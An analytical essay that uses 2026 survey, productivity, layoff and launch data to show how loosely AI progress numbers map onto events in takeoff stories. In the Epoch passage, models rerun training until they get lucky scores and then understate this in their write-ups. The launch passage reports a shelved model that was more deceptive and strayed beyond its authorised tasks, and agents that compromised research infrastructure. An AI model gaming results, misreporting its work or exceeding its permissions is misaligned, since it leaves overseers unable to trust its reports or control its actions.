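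The respondents were much further off on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the real figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, when the companies were earning about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated starting point therefore explains perhaps 40% of the shortfall, and the rest came from underestimating growth, which was almost fivefold.

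Even Cotra, who came third in the survey, underestimated revenue, predicting only about $17 billion. For December 2026 she forecast $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined, with a 60% chance of a figure between $60 billion and $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic have already passed her median forecast without xAI, but their total is well within her range. *AI 2027* did better than the survey on revenue, since its figure for OpenAI at the end of 2025 was only about 10% too low.

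The respondents overestimated public concern, as *AI 2027* did. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The result was about 0.6%, up from roughly 0.4% a year earlier. Some of those with the highest forecasts had expected job losses and safety fears to draw a surge of attention. People who follow AI closely may overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it, which gives writers a reason to be careful when they put crowds, polls and angry voters in AI stories.

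## What real announcements, layoffs and productivity studies reveal about the underlying numbers

Writers of AI stories turn a model's numbers into events. Trying to infer the number behind a real event shows how closely the two are linked. If research speedups of 1.2, 2 and 4 would all have led to the same announcement, a writer can use that announcement with any of the three.

### Coding uplift

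Coding uplift should be the easiest number to measure, because researchers can time similar work with and without AI. METR did this from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced developers on major open-source projects. The developers took real tasks from their to-do lists, split the large ones into pieces of an hour or two, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose which of the 246 tasks they could use AI for.

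The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

METR began a second study in August 2025, with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and lower pay. Uplift is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI, so the results that METR (2026) published convert as follows:

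| Developers | Change in time with AI | Uplift | Confidence interval for uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in early 2025 | +19% | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| 10 of the same people, from August 2025 | −18% | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| 47 new people, from August 2025 | −4% | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 |

Both of the later intervals include 1, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them held back some tasks for that reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks where AI wasn't allowed. Some ran several agents at once and did unrelated work while they waited, so they had trouble reporting how long a task had taken.

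Suppose the missing tasks make up 30% of a developer's work, measured by how long it would take by hand, and AI does them ten times as fast. If uplift on the other 70% is 1.22, the whole workload takes 0.7/1.22 + 0.3/10 = 0.60 of the time needed by hand, an uplift of about 1.7. Even if AI did the missing tasks instantly, uplift would be only 1.74. Missing tasks on that scale could explain most of the gap between METR's figure and Kokotajlo's estimate of 2, but not an uplift of 4.

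Averages also hide differences between people. The later study's overall speedup was about 6%, but *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) found effects from 5% to 25%, depending on the task and the developer.

#### Why Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure

The uplift of 4 is the geometric mean of answers to Anthropic's internal survey of April 2026, so a few very high answers have limited influence on it. The earlier survey's figure of 1.25 is fairly close to METR's results for the same period. The survey and trial results therefore differ less than they seem to, but nobody has run a trial that could check the April figure.

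Part of the rise is probably real, since the later survey covers better models and Anthropic's staff have more practice with these tools than most programmers. But some of it may come from what people count as work. For example, a developer might spend 30 hours of a 40-hour week on necessary tasks, with an uplift of 1.2, and 10 hours on extras such as polished charts, with an uplift of 10. By hand, this would have taken 36 + 100 = 136 hours, so the developer can honestly report an uplift of 3.4. But without AI, nobody would have spent 100 hours on the extras. If the extras are worth only 10 hours of ordinary work, AI has raised the value of the week's output by 15%.

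In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) therefore asked one question about speed and three about the value of what people produced. METR warns that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately, and the developers who thought they were faster when they were slower are an example.

According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. OpenAI didn't ask for a productivity multiplier in this question, but we can estimate one from the answer. If 60 people with agents get as much done as 100 without them, each person is 1.67 times as productive. If returns to headcount follow the square-root rule that Kokotajlo suggested for coders, the multiplier is only 1.29.

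The question closely resembles the choice between engineers and coding AIs that defines the Automated Coder, and is closer to that definition than time horizon or revenue is. But the survey covered whole teams and a hypothetical choice, so 40% doesn't mean that OpenAI is 40% of the way to the milestone.

The evidence is therefore consistent with AI speeding up coding today by a factor of anywhere from just above 1 to about 4. If coding takes half of research time, Amdahl's law implies that research as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1.02 to 1.6.

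### Research speedup

METR also tried to measure the speedup from research results. A small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on test scores, compute, headcount and AI use. METR published the findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest summary of the numbers:

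| Estimate | Growth compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main result | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance causes about 80% of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

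Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 leaves 0.72, so AI would have raised the pace of improvement to 1.72 times the old rate. The index also rises when a company trains on more chips, so this isn't yet a research speedup as takeoff models define it. *AI 2027* assumes that compute and algorithms each used to contribute half of progress, and that compute still contributes as much as before. On those assumptions, compute provides 0.5 of the 1.72 and algorithms provide 1.22, so algorithmic research would be running 1.22/0.5 = 2.4 times as fast as before.

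With METR's lowest and highest figures, the same steps give 1.2 and 4.0. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and 4 times as fast in March 2027. So one of the most thorough measurements yet at a real company is too imprecise to show whether research is slower than in the story's early 2026 or as fast as in its takeoff year. The calculation also ignores the AI help that existed in the earlier period, so the speedup compared with no AI at all would be higher.

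#### Announcements about thresholds

According to Anthropic's public risk report in August, AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which the central estimate was just below 2 and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

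"Not yet by a factor of 2" would be true whether the company's estimate was 1.1 or 1.97, so a reader can infer only that the estimate was below 2. The uncertainty in the estimate is much larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2. In a story, crossing such a threshold could set off an emergency meeting or a new law. A writer whose model gives 1.9 could justify including such an event or leaving it out.

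METR and Anthropic disagreed about a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

News reports lose further detail. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens by saying that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, but METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks and may not hold for research with vaguer goals. Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant abilities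 are getting harder to measure.

### The "automated research intern"

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced a milestone that would fit easily into a takeoff story. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company said it had met its goal, set the previous autumn, of having an "automated research intern" by September. OpenAI uses this term for an AI that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

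The definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed or how much help it may have. Over the previous six months, humans had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* (2026) report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, followed on 18 November. It includes estimates of how often agents succeed with no human intervention, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises:

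| Work given to agents | Earlier success rate | Latest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | Not given | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code to run and serve models | Not given | 25% (August to October) |

In the October figures, the odds of success are 46:54 for the shorter tasks and 35:65 for the longer ones, so doubling the length multiplies the odds by about 0.63. If that continues for two more doublings, the success rate on tasks of 16–32 hours, or two to four working days, is about 18%. This rough estimate rests on only two data points, but it suggests that an "intern" working alone would fail at most of the longest tasks in its definition. OpenAI's claim can still be true, because the definition allows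 human direction.

The rise from 23% to 46% is also hard to interpret because, as OpenAI cautions, researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Suppose agents always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks. If monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the work, overall success would rise from 30% to 47% with no improvement in the AI. The success rate could also understate the AI's improvement if researchers who trust the agents more begin to give them harder problems.

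#### Activity is easier to count than progress

In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and by October the figure was 5.7 per researcher. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI hasn't shown that 3.1 times the agent time produces 3.1 times the research. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's chip supply had also grown.

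Spending has grown faster still. At list prices, the median researcher used over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* fits a trend to these figures. A switch to more expensive models would raise spending even if the agents did no more work. A writer who treated spending as a measure of research speed would have research running 4,096 times as fast after a year of monthly doublings.

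Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of the work from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by how long they would take people and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Since 26% is a share of all the work and OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on delegated work, comparing them can't show which company is ahead.

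#### Epoch AI's test of a whole research project

A month after OpenAI's announcement, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) gave the answer "Not yet". In their test for Epoch AI, an AI had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, without having seen the paper. The human method, SDPO, has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on GPUs (the chips used for AI) and no internet access.

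Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method also slowed training, and adjusting for time cut the figure to 15%. Fable 5's technique didn't help. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until they got better scores by chance, and they played this down or left it out in their write-ups. A human would have to check every result, so such an AI would save less labour.

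Newer models that probably had the paper in their training data also failed to match it fully. GPT-6 Astra did best, apparently by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Owen and Bye conclude that coming up with ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks. They also note that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

The test used only one human discovery, so its percentages could be quite different for another. It also requires much more than OpenAI's definition of an intern, under which people choose the tasks. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers complained about agents' judgement and credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that the company's coding agent had helped to produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

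"Company builds automated research intern" and "AI fails to automate research" were therefore both accurate headlines within five weeks of each other. Either would fit a story set in autumn 2026, but a reader couldn't work out the research speedup from either.

### Layoffs

Layoffs are even weaker evidence of the fraction of tasks automated. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The total equals 0.13% of the roughly 160 million payroll jobs in the United States. US employers lay off or discharge around 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, and AI was the stated reason for about 0.3% of those cases.

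The overall job market shows no clear sign of them either. HRD America's report on the November 2026 figures put unemployment at 4.0%, with payrolls down by 6,000. If none of the 208,000 had found new work, they would account for only about 0.1 percentage points of that rate. Goldman also estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, so its figures could support a story in which AI creates more jobs than it destroys.

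A figure of 0.13% would probably understate AI's share of the country's work. Korinek and colleagues estimated that AI did or assisted with 1.4% of the economy's labour in mid-2026, about ten times as much. AI could have done or assisted with most of that work without anyone losing a job.

#### From lost jobs back to automated tasks

Even perfect data on job losses wouldn't be enough. Suppose an industry has lost 10% of its jobs and AI is the only cause. With the demand formula from the example of cheaper output, and prices that fall in step with labour, the share of work automated depends on the price elasticity *e*:

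share automated = 1 − 0.9^(1/(1 − e))

| Price elasticity of demand | Share of the industry's work that AI took over |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 19% |
| 0.75 | 34% |
| 0.9 | 65% |

If *e* is above 1, automation would have added jobs, so it can't explain the loss. A writer could attribute the same 10% job loss to AI that does a tenth of the work or to AI that does most of it.

#### Whether companies' reasons are reliable

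Companies have incentives both to overstate and to understate AI's role in layoffs. One with falling sales may blame AI because that sounds better to investors, while one that has replaced people with AI may keep quiet to avoid bad publicity. When a company says it cut jobs "because of AI", it may also mean that AI already does the work, that managers expect it to soon, or that the company needs the money for chips.

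Employers could distort the count more by failing to mention AI than by wrongly blaming it. If half of the 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI had other causes, the count would be 104,000 too high. But employers laid off or discharged about 71 million people over the same period. If AI was behind 1% of the cases in which they didn't mention it, the count would be about 710,000 too low.

Even a better count of layoffs would leave out people companies never hired. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, suggests that hiring and labour force participation may be better measures than unemployment.

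#### Studies of firms and occupations

Researchers can avoid relying on the reasons companies give by comparing occupations or firms that differ in their exposure to AI. The timing of the fall in job postings makes the comparison of occupations inconclusive, and studies of firms can even link AI use to job growth. The newsletter describes an analysis by the expense-management company Ramp and the data provider Revelio Labs, in which heavy users of AI increased their headcount by 10–12% compared with similar firms that were slower to adopt it, and early-career headcount also grew.

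Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini of Harvard responded that this evidence can't show whether AI leads firms to hire or whether growing firms buy AI along with everything else. The heavy users may also have taken business from their rivals, which would have moved jobs between firms without adding any overall. So the study doesn't show that AI creates jobs, but it is a good reason not to infer automation directly from a company's headcount.

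The best AIs may also be further from replacing staff than their test scores suggest. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that scored highest on its capabilities index.

Layoffs could still rise sharply. Goldman Sachs expects AI to temporarily displace over 9% of the American workforce during a ten-year transition. Spread evenly over the decade, that would be well over 100,000 people a month, more than 20 times the monthly average in its count so far. A story with layoffs on that scale would fit the bank's forecast, but the layoffs of 2023 to 2026 are very weak evidence for that forecast.

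### Product launches

A launch date gives better information, but it only sets the latest date by which a model's abilities existed. A model released in November had its abilities by then, and may have had them for months.

On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether an AI behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. A timeline of OpenAI's progress based only on its launches would leave out GPT-6.1 Astra.

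Safety problems had already disrupted work at an earlier stage. On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its results) on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, the company restricted where researchers could run Astra because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

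In the following week, compute for Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Compute for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. Those percentages imply that total use fell by only about 2%. A takeoff model that tracked the company's total compute would have shown almost no change, although the restrictions had cut work on its most advanced models by more than half.

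Strategy also affects how companies use their chips and models. When OpenAI restricted Astra, researchers found other uses for the chips, but managers at another company might have left them idle or sold the capacity to customers. Companies can also keep a finished model for their own research, as OpenBrain does with Agent-3.

Greater capability can lengthen the delay before a model's public release. OpenAI restricted Astra in August because the model seemed unusually good at hacking, and a weaker model wouldn't have needed the same precautions. A writer who always has stronger AIs reach the public sooner would get cases like this wrong.
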